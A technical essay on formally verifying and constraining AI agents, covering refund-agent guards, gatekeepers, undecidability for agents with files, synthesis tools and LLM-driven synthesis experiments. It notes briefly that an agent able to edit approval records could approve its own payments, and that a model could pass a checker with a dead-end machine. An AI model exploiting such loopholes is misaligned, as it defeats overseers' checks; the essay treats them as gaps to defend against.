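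AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the commercial case with a calculation reported in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps gets through 1,000 steps without one only about 35% of the time. (If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) Rare errors therefore matter in long tasks, but the calculation counts every kind of error, and a guard stops only those that break a rule. It would not stop an agent from refunding the wrong one of two approved orders, for example. When a guard blocks an action, the agent still has to find another way to finish the task.

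Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) describes Greenlight as mathematically proving that agents keep within bounds. Shawn Bice of AWS made a narrower claim, reported in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has modeled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several. His example of a rule was that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. A guard can enforce part of this rule by blocking the agent from canceling a ticket until it has booked a replacement. But if the airline cancels the flight, the passenger is stranded until the agent acts, and a guard that only blocks actions cannot make it act.

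### Gatekeepers

Amazon's rules concern tool calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a more ambitious family of approaches that would check what the calls do to the world. These approaches have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

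Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, took up this idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme's original aim was to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that uses world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. A gatekeeper would let a capable but untrusted system act only where it can give such a guarantee. It is therefore much larger than the refund guard and could itself be a powerful AI. Trust would rest on the program that checks its proofs, and that program can stay small.

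In the refund service, a Dogwood rule can ensure that every refund above $500 follows an approval, while a gatekeeper could in principle limit the probability that a customer never receives money the shop owes. That guarantee would cover the agent's failures to act as well as its actions, but it would require a model of how quickly supervisors respond, how often payments fail and what customers do when they have to wait. Engineers have such models for power grids and aircraft, where physics supplies most of the equations. For a conversation with a customer, the world model would have to predict what people say and do, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

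## The case that small controllers cannot do the job

The refund guard blocks forbidden payments and leaves everything else to a language model. Sceptics see this division of labor as evidence that the large model does the difficult work and the small controller handles only the easy part. They also argue that an agent with access to files is no longer a finite-state system, and that a proof about a controller holds for a mathematical model rather than for the shop itself.

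### Tasks without a known small policy

Something must turn customer messages such as "The blue one never turned up, can you sort this out?" into the refund controller's two yes-or-no inputs. A controller that read such messages directly would need a table entry for each one, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. A short table would require a short rule for sorting these strings into a few groups, and nobody knows one. Language models sort them well, but their rule is spread over billions of weights.

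Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to run only as code that carries a proof of its safety, but they concede that machine-learned translators and chatbots "outperform anything humans know how to code". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification but regards verified software as an uncompetitive substitute for generally capable AI. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that "explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning is best at". People should use explicit software where it performs better, but the remaining tasks will still need learned systems, which bring their own risks.

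A related objection is that a small controller may fail when something unexpected happens. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) distinguishes workflows, which break a task into a structured sequence of model and tool calls, from autonomous agents, which choose each action based on what has happened so far. State machines can structure an agent's work too, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that they consistently improve performance. But their designers fix the states before the agent starts, so the agent may meet something that no state can represent. For example, a customer's bank may already have reversed the charge by the time the supervisor approves the refund. The two-state controller has no memory state for this, so it pays the customer a second time. *Separable Pathways* proposes a structure that can grow while the agent runs. Each extension would need a new check, which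 takes moments for a small controller, but someone would also have to notice that the specification needs a rule about bank reversals.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are powerful because they can learn, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. They therefore propose using AI tools to extract the learned algorithm as code, then proving the code correct. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated method examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The verification language Dafny then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

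Nobody has turned a network that understands customers' messages into provable code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Their argument is also about provable code, which need not be small. A program that understood messages as well as a language model might have millions of lines, too many for a person to read even though a computer could check them.

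A large program need not be a problem if only the checker has to be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. A checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore search for a program and its proof while people trust only the checker. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku to illustrate the same asymmetry, since a solved puzzle takes seconds to check. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, and now produce computer-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades.

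In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Wentworth argues that this intuition comes from problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and that it can fail outside that class. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme avoids this problem because the checker rejects any program without a valid proof, although this means rejecting some harmless programs. The scheme still requires a formal statement of what the program must do. Such a statement is easy to write for addition, but nobody has written one for "understands what the customer wants".

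Another version of the competence argument relies on the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat hand-coded knowledge. Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the lesson favors learning and search, and that AI tools for formal modeling and proof use both. Reactive synthesis also uses search, but it searches for a controller that meets a given specification, so more computing power does not help if the specification is missing.

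The competence argument is strongest against synthesized or extracted controllers that are meant to be the whole agent in an open-ended task. Some small controllers perform well. Lexpop's three-state controller for the drone task came close to the trained network and clearly beat the solver SAYNT, but the drone has a finite list of observations, unlike a customer-service agent.

A guard can be much less competent than the agent it restricts. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested this on booking tasks, keeping the rules, the model and the episodes fixed and varying only how a record of the task's state reached the agent. In some setups, the agent saw the record or an explanation of its implications, and results improved with the agent's capability. In another, a monitor refused every booking that conflicted with the record. Results there stayed flat as agents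 became more capable, because they depended on whether the record was correct, not on whether the agent obeyed it.

The guard still has to recognize a violation. It can compare a refund with a $500 limit, but to enforce "do not mislead the customer" it would have to understand the reply, and the competence argument would then apply to the guard too. Ammann accepts this limit and does not consider the gatekeeper approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language "is such an open domain". Electrical grids and supply chains suit it better. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, complains that advocates point to such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to current and near-future AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary.

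### An agent that uses the world as memory

The refund controller gets by with two memory states because its past matters in only one respect, which is whether a request is open. In *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, Vardhan, a fellow of the Dovetail research fellowship, gives a general characterization of the behaviors that finite memory allows. A deterministic behavior assigns a sequence of actions to every sequence of observations. Some finite-state controller implements it if and only if it meets three conditions:

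- **One action per observation.** The action sequence is always as long as the observation sequence.
- **Causality.** Later observations never change earlier actions. This excludes Pnueli's device that must grant access now if and only if a request comes later.
- **Finite memory.** Call two histories equivalent if the agent would act identically after both of them, whatever observations came next. All possible histories must fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones.

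Every finite-state controller meets the last condition because histories that lead to the same memory state are equivalent, so there are at most as many groups as memory states. For the converse, Vardhan uses the groups themselves as memory states. When a new observation arrives, the controller moves to the group of the extended history and takes the last action that the behavior prescribes for that history. Because the histories in a group are equivalent, the result is the same whichever one the controller starts from. The refund controller's behavior has two groups, histories without an open request and histories with one. The construction therefore returns *idle* and *waiting*, and no smaller machine behaves the same way.

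The refund rules would no longer meet the finite-memory condition if every request needed its own payment, instead of one payment settling all open requests. After three unpaid requests, the agent would have to pay at the next three approvals but not at the fourth. After four unpaid requests, it would have to pay at the fourth too. Histories with different numbers of open requests are therefore never equivalent. Since that number has no limit, no finite-state controller can follow the rule.

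An ordinary software agent would write the open requests to a file, but this creates a difficulty that a commenter on Vardhan's post pointed out. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, has a head with finitely many states and an unlimited tape that the head reads and writes. The head is a finite automaton, so the commenter asked how a finite-state agent differs from a Turing machine if the agent's world contains something that works like a tape.

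Vardhan replied that the theorem limits only the agent's internal memory. If the environment records the agent's actions and later shows them to the agent as observations, agent and environment together can do things that a finite automaton alone cannot. To find out whether the combined system is finite-state, one has to model the environment too. Model checking searches the product of controller and environment. If the environment contains a file that can grow without limit, the product is infinite, and an exhaustive search may never end.

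Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, worked out how much checking survives with each kind of memory. They describe an agent as a finite control program with some memory and a component, such as an LLM, that chooses among the moves the program permits. A trace is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The kind of memory determines which sets of traces an agent can have:

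| Memory | Example | Possible traces | Decidable | Undecidable in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | a fixed rule-based workflow | regular (a finite automaton recognizes them) | whether the agent can reach an unsafe state, and with what probability | none of these questions |
| A stack | a manager agent that delegates to workers | context-free (an automaton with a stack recognizes them) | whether the agent can reach an unsafe state | whether two agents have the same traces |
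| Unlimited reading and writing | an agent that keeps its own files | recursively enumerable (a program can list them one by one) | questions about runs of limited length | whether the agent can ever reach an unsafe state |

A stack is a pile of notes in which the agent can read only the top one. An agent that books flights might stop to check a calendar, put a note about the unfinished booking on the stack, and remove the note when it returns. Such interruptions can be nested to any depth, so the memory is unlimited, but a checker can still determine whether the agent can ever reach an unsafe state. However, there is no general method for proving that a new version of the agent permits exactly the same traces as the old one.

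With unlimited files, even the approval rule becomes undecidable. For any computer program, we can build an agent that simulates it, keeps its data in a file, and pays a refund without approval if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any such agent ever breaks the approval rule could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Limiting each agent's memory does not help if a team shares an unlimited file. Koohestani and colleagues show that several bounded agents remain finite-state when combined, but that sharing such a store gives them the power of a Turing machine.

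Advocates of verification accept the theorem but reject the conclusion drawn from it. In the comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro writes that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. Koohestani and colleagues similarly advise designers to choose the weakest kind of memory that suffices for the task and have the software framework around the agent enforce it. A flight-booking agent can store its destination, date and budget in a few fields with finitely many possible values. A model checker can then put a limit on the probability that it books without the user's confirmation. Only tasks such as open-ended research, where the notes keep growing, need unlimited memory. The refund agent that owes a payment for every request could accept at most 20 open requests and hand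 any others to a human. It would then need 21 memory states, one for each count from 0 to 20.

Some agent software already works this way. *MarkovSim* (2026) uses LLM agents with bounded context to run long computer simulations. A finite-state machine moves the agent from generation to verification, and to a refinement state if a check fails. The agent can proceed to the next step of its plan only after passing a check.

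A limit on storage helps only if the designer also simplifies. Real files are finite, but even a one-kilobyte file has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶, which is too many for any program to examine one by one. The designer has to reduce them to a few relevant facts, such as the number of open requests, and the proof then depends on having chosen the right facts.

The framework must also track all of the agent's memory. Koohestani and colleagues warn that an LLM's context window, the text it can take into account at once, acts as memory. If the framework records the state as *idle* while the prompt still contains yesterday's argument with a customer, that argument can influence what the model does. Their classification also leaves out the power of external tools. An agent with tightly bounded memory in the framework may still call a database that works like a tape, the case the commenter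 on Vardhan's post raised.

This argument weakens the case for extraction most. Lexpop solves one linear equation for each product state, and an unlimited file would make the number of product states infinite. A trained agent that rereads its own notes would also keep producing observations that have no entry in the table.

The refund guard is much less exposed, because its proof covers any LLM, including one that keeps files. But the agent must not be able to change the guard's records. If the agent can edit the database that holds the approvals, it can approve its own payments.

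A synthesized controller's proof covers every sequence of inputs, so the approval rule still holds if those inputs depend on an unlimited file. But if the controller looks up earlier refunds in a file to enforce a rule such as "never refund the same order twice", the specification must assume that the file returns what the controller wrote.

### A proof about a model

Dickson's objection, unlike the argument about memory, would still apply if every agent were small and finite. Dickson writes, "Mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world." The essay's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that flaws in the onboard code would not make the software fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor broke.

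Dickson's essay responds to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson replies that the threats people worry about most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model this way. Even with a good model, a prover would need detailed data on the present state of the world, and such data rarely exist.

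Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but thinks modeling and specification are harder, so recent progress in automated proof does not resolve the objection. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism of world models: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

Ammann answers that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model may limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If every behavior the model allows is safe, the real system is safe too.

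The refund agent's environment model lets requests and approvals come in any order, so the proof of the approval rule does not depend on predicting what people will do. The proof only requires the input *a* to be true exactly when a supervisor has approved. The duty to pay is harder to defend this way because it needs the assumption GF *a*, which excludes a supervisor who never answers, even though a real supervisor might never answer. Overapproximation therefore supports safety rules much better than liveness rules.

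For the same reason, Dickson's objection affects the three constructive approaches differently. A guard that enforces only safety rules can work with a very permissive model. A synthesized controller needs environment assumptions for its liveness guarantees. The exact performance figures for extracted controllers are the most affected, because Lexpop calculates them from specific transition probabilities, which may be wrong.

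Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor that compares the system's observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee really held. This criticism goes too far if the guarantee is conditional, because engineers then have a reason to monitor whether its assumptions hold.

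Dickson also objects that a proof may describe a different system from the one in use. Someone who talks to a refund agent over the internet cannot tell whether it runs the software that the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system, though this requires hardware that nobody has tampered with. Systems also change after the proof is complete. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A more likely problem for a refund agent is that the payment provider changes its software and the proof no longer applies.

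The dispute over DNA synthesis shows that advocates who lack a model can use a list instead. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems should synthesize only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson objected that this would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. Omohundro later explained that experts would list the permitted sequences and a gatekeeper would stop the machine from producing any others, and that the idea was never to calculate which sequences are safe. Checking sequences against a list is feasible, but the experts are then responsible for the list's safety.

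This does not work for harms that nobody can list. A commenter on Dickson's essay describes a program that sends a database server a series of ordinary requests which together trigger an unknown bug. A rule against this would have to describe every way permitted actions can combine to damage another system. The approval rule for refunds has the same kind of gap. It checks whether a supervisor approved the payment, not whether the customer deserves the money, so the agent can satisfy the rule on every run and still pay a fraudster who deceived the supervisor.

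## How far synthesis scales

Even where a small controller would suffice, a tool has to find it. The refund game had 20 positions, so a person could solve it by hand. But the length of a formula doesn't reliably predict the size of the resulting game, nor does the size of the game reliably predict the size of the controller.

In one family of benchmarks, for example, each output must always equal the neighboring input, so the controller only copies its inputs and needs no memory. Yet Křetínský and colleagues report that the automaton for these formulas becomes astronomically large as the number of inputs grows, and their own tool, SemML 2.0, times out. Another tool, ltlsynt, detects how the outputs correspond to the inputs before it builds any automaton and finishes in under a second.

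### Short formulas with enormous controllers

For other formulas, every correct controller is enormous. Suppose the refund shop numbers its orders in binary, with n digits, and the supervisor approves each order separately. At every step, the inputs b₁ to bₙ carry an order number. Normally this is an order that the supervisor is approving. At one step a further input, q, is true, and the number is that of an order for which a customer wants a refund. The agent must pay at that step if the supervisor approved this order earlier, and must not pay otherwise. For runs in which q is true only once, LTL can express the rule as

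F(q ∧ p) ↔ F(¬q ∧ F q ∧ (b₁ ↔ F(q ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F(q ∧ bₙ))).

The left side means that the agent pays at the customer's step. On the right, F(q ∧ b₁) holds before that step exactly if the first digit of the customer's number is 1. The whole right side therefore means that the same number appeared at some earlier step. The specification requires this only if q is true at most once, but the agent can't know whether another customer will follow, so it has to answer the first one correctly. Each additional digit adds one clause to the formula.

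Now take two histories in which the supervisor has approved different sets of orders. At least one order belongs to only one of the sets. If a customer asks about that order next, the agent must pay after one history and refuse after the other, so the histories have to lead to different memory states. The controller needs a memory state for every possible set of approved orders:

| Digits in an order number | Orders | Memory states needed |
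|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

In general the controller needs 2^(2ⁿ) memory states, so a better search can't find a smaller one. The requirement it enforces is ordinary. Amazon's example rule for a bank, which ties each approval to one charge, has the same form. A guard can enforce that rule only because it stores the history of approvals.

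The same example shows where the two exponentials in the classical method come from. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the customer's order number at the start, remember it and note whether the supervisor approves it. This takes about 2 · 2ⁿ states, or roughly 2,000 for ten binary digits. Because a deterministic automaton can't guess which order the customer will ask about, its state has to record the whole set of approved orders. For LTL formulas in general, *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez et al., 2022) gives exponential time for building the nondeterministic automaton and doubly exponential time for building the deterministic one.

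LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning that an algorithm can solve every instance within that time, and every other problem solvable within that time can be efficiently translated into a synthesis problem. In the usual hardness proof, a short formula forces the controller to write out the computation of a machine with 2ⁿ memory cells, identified by n-bit numbers, while the environment chooses some of the machine's moves. Some problems in this class provably need more than exponential time, so synthesis does too in the worst case. This lower bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

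Restricting the formulas to GR(1) avoids this worst case, but the number of states in the design still doubles with every yes-or-no variable.

### The cost of solving the game

Once a tool has the deterministic automaton, it still has to solve a parity game. The winner always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position, and this strategy is a short proof of who wins that a program can check quickly. Because such a proof exists whichever player wins, the problem is in both NP and coNP. Researchers have asked since at least 1991 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

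In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues found an algorithm for parity games that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is close to polynomial (*Favorite Theorems*, a 2024 post on the blog Computational Complexity). The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of colors. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) claims a polynomial algorithm, with running time proportional to n²(n + m) for a game with n positions and m moves. Researchers do not seem to have accepted that this settles whether a polynomial algorithm exists. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model produced, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games and two related kinds of game. The one for parity games would be of little interest if a polynomial algorithm were established.

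A polynomial algorithm for parity games would not make LTL synthesis much easier in the worst case. Take a game with N = 2^(2ⁿ) positions and 2ⁿ colors, roughly what a formula of length n can produce. An older algorithm, which takes about N^c steps for c colors, needs 2^(2²ⁿ) steps, and a polynomial one that takes N³ steps needs 2^(3·2ⁿ). Both numbers are doubly exponential, and writing down the game already takes doubly exponential time.

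Solving the game is rarely the obstacle in practice either. Jacobs and colleagues report that in the competition's first parity-game contests, tools solved most games easily and spent much of their time reading the input and building an internal representation. Knor, a solver that stores sets of positions compactly, solved 216 of 217 games that the organizers had chosen because they were hard. For tools that translate a formula into a game, Jacobs and colleagues identify building the complete deterministic automaton as the bottleneck.

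### What symbolic tools solve

The annual SYNTCOMP competition, which began in 2014, compares synthesis tools on a shared library of specifications. The LTL specifications come from hardware components, games, and research projects. In 2021 the median one had four inputs, three outputs and about 900 characters, and the largest had over 330,000. The organizers generate larger versions of a specification when tools find the existing ones too easy, so the share solved is a poor measure of progress. The winner solved 98% of 346 specifications in 2020 and 90% of 942 a year later.

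In 2025 the library contained 1,586 LTL specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. *Natural Synthesis* reports that ltlsynt solved 1,297 and SemML 1,295. Křetínský and colleagues attribute SemML's second place to an easily fixed crash on some new benchmarks.

In April 2026 they released SemML 2.0, which chooses more carefully which parts of the automaton to build and is much better at turning a winning strategy into a controller. They ran it against its rivals on 1,585 of the competition's specifications, allowing 30 minutes for each:

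| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Solved with a Mealy machine as output | Solved with a circuit as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

Every tool solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and no tool solved another 128. The tools differ only on the remaining specifications, roughly 530 of them. The refund specification, with its three variables, would be among the easy ones. A designer can expect an answer within seconds for a few rules about a few facts, but not for a controller that tracks a thousand separate orders.

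### Two experiments with language models

A language model can propose a controller without building an automaton or a game. Two experiments tested this approach in 2026 and came to opposite conclusions.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, published in March, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 competition specifications known to be realizable, and tested the results with the model checker nuXmv. GPT-5 solved 229, while ltlsynt produced controllers for 396. GPT-5 averaged 107 seconds per success, compared with 4.6 seconds for ltlsynt.

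In *Natural Synthesis*, published in May, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues used newer models and a loop:

1. The model receives the specification and writes a design in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.
2. A program translates the Verilog into a circuit, and nuXmv checks the circuit against the specification.
3. If the circuit breaks a rule, the model receives the counterexample run and repairs the design. Schmitt and colleagues allowed two repairs.

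GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt, 1,449 after one repair and 1,467 after two. Gemini 3.1 Pro started lower, at 1,193, and gained more from the repairs, ending at 1,355. The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Specifications | 433, all realizable | 1,586, realizable or not |
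| Reasoning | medium, with at most 16,384 tokens of output | highest setting |
| Form of the answer | circuit, or state machine in nuXmv's own language | Verilog |
| Feedback | none | up to two counterexamples |
| Solved by the model | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
| Solved by ltlsynt | 396 (91%) | 1,297 (82%) |

Schmitt and colleagues list GPT-5's result as 229 out of 1,586 specifications, but this earlier model was tested on only 433 of them, so the figure makes it look much weaker than it was.

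Of the 204 specifications GPT-5 did not solve, 72 exhausted its token budget, 51 led to answers with syntax errors, 41 led to designs that nuXmv could not check in time, and only 40 led to designs that the checker found to violate the formula. When GPT-5 had to write circuits as bare lists of gates instead of Verilog, it solved only 150 specifications and made syntax errors in 145. Verilog is more compact, since one line can combine the signals of 27 clients, which would take dozens of gates.

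Reasoning had the largest measured effect, though the gains shrank as token use rose. Without any reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved 123 specifications. With about 1,000 tokens on average it solved 911, with 3,450 it solved 1,287, and with 6,900 it solved 1,392. A larger token budget can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments, because GPT-5.5 at its medium setting and without feedback almost matched ltlsynt's competition score while using fewer tokens than GPT-5, whose answers averaged almost 9,000. The newer model and the more convenient language probably account for much of the improvement, though nobody has tested GPT-5 with Verilog to separate their effects.

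The lead over symbolic tools is also smaller than the comparison with the 2025 winner suggests. SemML 2.0, which appeared a month before *Natural Synthesis*, solved 1,391 specifications with a Mealy machine as output. This reduces GPT-5.5's lead from 170 to about 76, though the time limits and computers differed. The specifications had also been public for years. Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments, but the models' training data may still have included similar designs. GPT-5.5's advantage is clearer on large instances. For 57 families of specifications, each at the largest size in the competition, SemML and ltlsynt solved 19, while GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average.

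### An unreliable proposer and a reliable check

GPT-5.5's first attempt failed on almost 200 specifications, but the 1,467 solutions are as trustworthy as the checker, because nuXmv's proof doesn't depend on where a design came from. A poor proposer can reduce the number of specifications the loop solves, but it can't make an accepted design wrong.

The guarantee holds only if the check leaves no loophole. A machine written in nuXmv's own language can reach a state with no next step. No infinite runs start from that state, so any statement about all of them is trivially true. A model could use this to pass the check for any specification without solving it. Egolf and colleagues therefore also had nuXmv confirm that each machine could always continue. They checked that each machine was deterministic by running two copies on the same inputs and confirming that they never diverged. A fault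 in the checker, or in the program that translates Verilog into a circuit, would still undermine the guarantee.

The loop can also prove that no controller exists. Schmitt and colleagues asked any model that judged a specification unrealizable to write a winning strategy for the environment, also in Verilog. The checker can confirm that every run under this strategy breaks a rule. Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealizable. The classical method's remaining advantage is that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time and memory, whereas a model may keep proposing faulty designs forever.

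The loop also depends more heavily on model checking than symbolic synthesis does. ltlsynt's method guarantees a correct result if its code has no bugs. In the March experiment, nuXmv could not check 42 of ltlsynt's 396 controllers within ten minutes, but Egolf and colleagues still counted them as solved. The competition's organizers likewise assume that a symbolic tool's controller is correct if it is too large to check, which Jacobs and colleagues say happened only a handful of times between 2018 and 2021. A language model's design has no such guarantee, so it counts as a failure if the checker can't finish. Schmitt and colleagues report that a significant share of their unsolved cases ended this way. Some of those designs may be correct, and a faster model checker would identify them.

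### Designs for any number of clients

A shop that adds supervisors, or a chip that adds processors, would benefit from a design that works for any number of them. Finding such a design is called parameterized synthesis, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can do it in general. Checking that a given design works for every size is also undecidable. The system is finite at each size, but there are infinitely many sizes, so an exhaustive search can't cover them all.

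Schmitt and colleagues nevertheless asked language models for such designs. One of the 57 families is the completion detector, which signals when all its clients have reported since its last signal. The design has one bit for each client. A report sets the client's bit, and when all bits are set, the detector signals and clears them. In Verilog, the version for any number of clients is the 27-client version with n in place of 27.

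The checker tested each design at several sizes, up to the largest in the competition. A counterexample at any size proves that the design is wrong, and the model received it as feedback. A design that passes every test is correct at those sizes but may fail at the next one. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 35.7 designs that passed at every tested size, and feedback did not raise its average. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 35 without feedback and 38.3 with it. These designs were only tested, whereas the 1,467 solutions for fixed sizes were proved correct.

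A particular design may still be provable for all sizes, even without a general algorithm. For the detector, the invariant is that a client's bit is set exactly when the client has reported since the last signal. This holds at the start, and every step preserves it, whatever the number of clients. A person or an AI system could write this argument in a proof assistant, which would check it for all sizes at once. Schmitt and colleagues did not attempt such proofs.

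### Small, checkable and readable

SYNTCOMP also scores the size of the solutions. In the version of the score that Křetínský and colleagues use, a solution of size s receives

2 − log₁₀((s + 1)/(r + 1))

points, where r is the size of the smallest solution that any of the compared tools found. For a circuit, size is the number of gates and latches, where a latch stores one bit. For a Mealy machine, it is the number of states and transitions. The refund controller fits into a circuit with one latch and three gates. Let the latch w be 1 while a request is waiting, and let one gate compute u, which is true if r or w is. The agent pays if u and a are both true, and the next value of w is 1 if u is true and a is false. If another tool's circuit for the same rules had 49 gates and latches, it would receive 2 − log₁₀(50/5) = 1 point.

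SemML 2.0 averaged 1.92 points for Mealy machines, so its machines were typically about 20% larger than the smallest found. Strix averaged 1.70 and ltlsynt 1.68, so their machines were typically about twice the smallest size. For circuits, the averages were 1.85 for Strix, 1.82 for SemML 2.0 and 1.28 for ltlsynt. Each tool's average covers only the specifications it solved. A faster mode of SemML 2.0 produced circuits for 17 more specifications, but its average score fell to 1.59.

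These scores are relative to other tools, so a circuit that gets two points may still have thousands of gates. They also don't measure readability. SemML 2.0 reduces the number of states in its machine but also builds a circuit from the unreduced machine, because the reduction can destroy regularities that would have kept the circuit small. Schmitt and colleagues don't report the sizes of their models' circuits or whether people could understand the Verilog.

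Some Verilog designs are easy to understand even though they have a huge number of memory states. Every correct detector for 27 clients needs more than 134 million memory states. Suppose two histories differ in which clients have reported, and client 5 has reported only in the first. If the clients missing from the first history then report and no others do, the detector must signal after the first history but not after the second, where client 5 is still missing. It therefore needs a different memory state for each of the 2²⁷ − 1 sets that leave out at least one client. No one could read a table with that many rows, but the program takes about 20 lines, and an engineer can follow it in a minute. A controller can be readable because its state table is small or because it is a short program with a clear structure. The agent that remembers approved orders would also be easy to read as a program,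 since it only looks up the customer's order in a list.

The proof covers every run, so a checked design meets the requirements in the specification even if nobody can read it. But an unreadable design is much less useful for finding out whether the specification was right, because behavior that the rules permit but nobody wants can go unnoticed in a large circuit. For example, a circuit with a 20-latch counter could pay promptly for a million steps and then start waiting for a second approval before paying. It would pass the check and probably every test. A controller with two memory states is too small to contain such a counter.

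When a controller is unreadable, designers can use the model checker to find out whether the agent ever pays without a request, or ever withholds an approved payment. They get an exact answer with an example run, but find only the problems that somebody thinks to check for. A tool by Křetínský and colleagues labels each state of the automaton with the formulas that remain to be satisfied, so *waiting* would be labeled F p. They propose using these labels to explain a controller's behavior while it runs, but have not yet tried it.

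## How much memory an agent needs when it cannot see everything

The two-state refund controller can observe both facts its rules depend on, which are whether a request has arrived and whether approval is present. Many agents can observe only some of the facts their rules depend on. An agent may not be able to tell whether a supervisor who hasn't replied is busy or has gone home, and a robot may detect the color of the floor but not which cell it is in. Such agents have to infer the hidden facts from past observations, so their memory has to hold whatever that inference needs.

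### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of this situation is the POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and two tables of probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(y | s) is the probability of observing y in state s. The designer knows both tables, but the agent receives only the observations while it runs.

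The agent could base each decision on its whole history, but the history grows forever. The belief summarizes it as a probability b(s) for every state s, given everything observed and done so far. An agent that knows its belief can act as well as one that remembers the whole history. After action a and observation y, the new belief is

b′(s) = O(y | s) · Σ P(s | s₀, a) · b(s₀) / N,

where the sum runs over all previous states s₀, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum predicts where the action has led, and the factor O(y | s) then favors the states that make the observation likely.

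Suppose that for each refund request the supervisor is equally likely to be at work or away, and the agent can't see which. A supervisor at work answers at each step with probability 1/2, and an absent one never answers. The agent's belief that the supervisor is at work starts at 1/2. After one silent step it is (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + 1 · ½) = 1/3, after two it is 1/5, and after k it is 1/(2ᵏ + 1).

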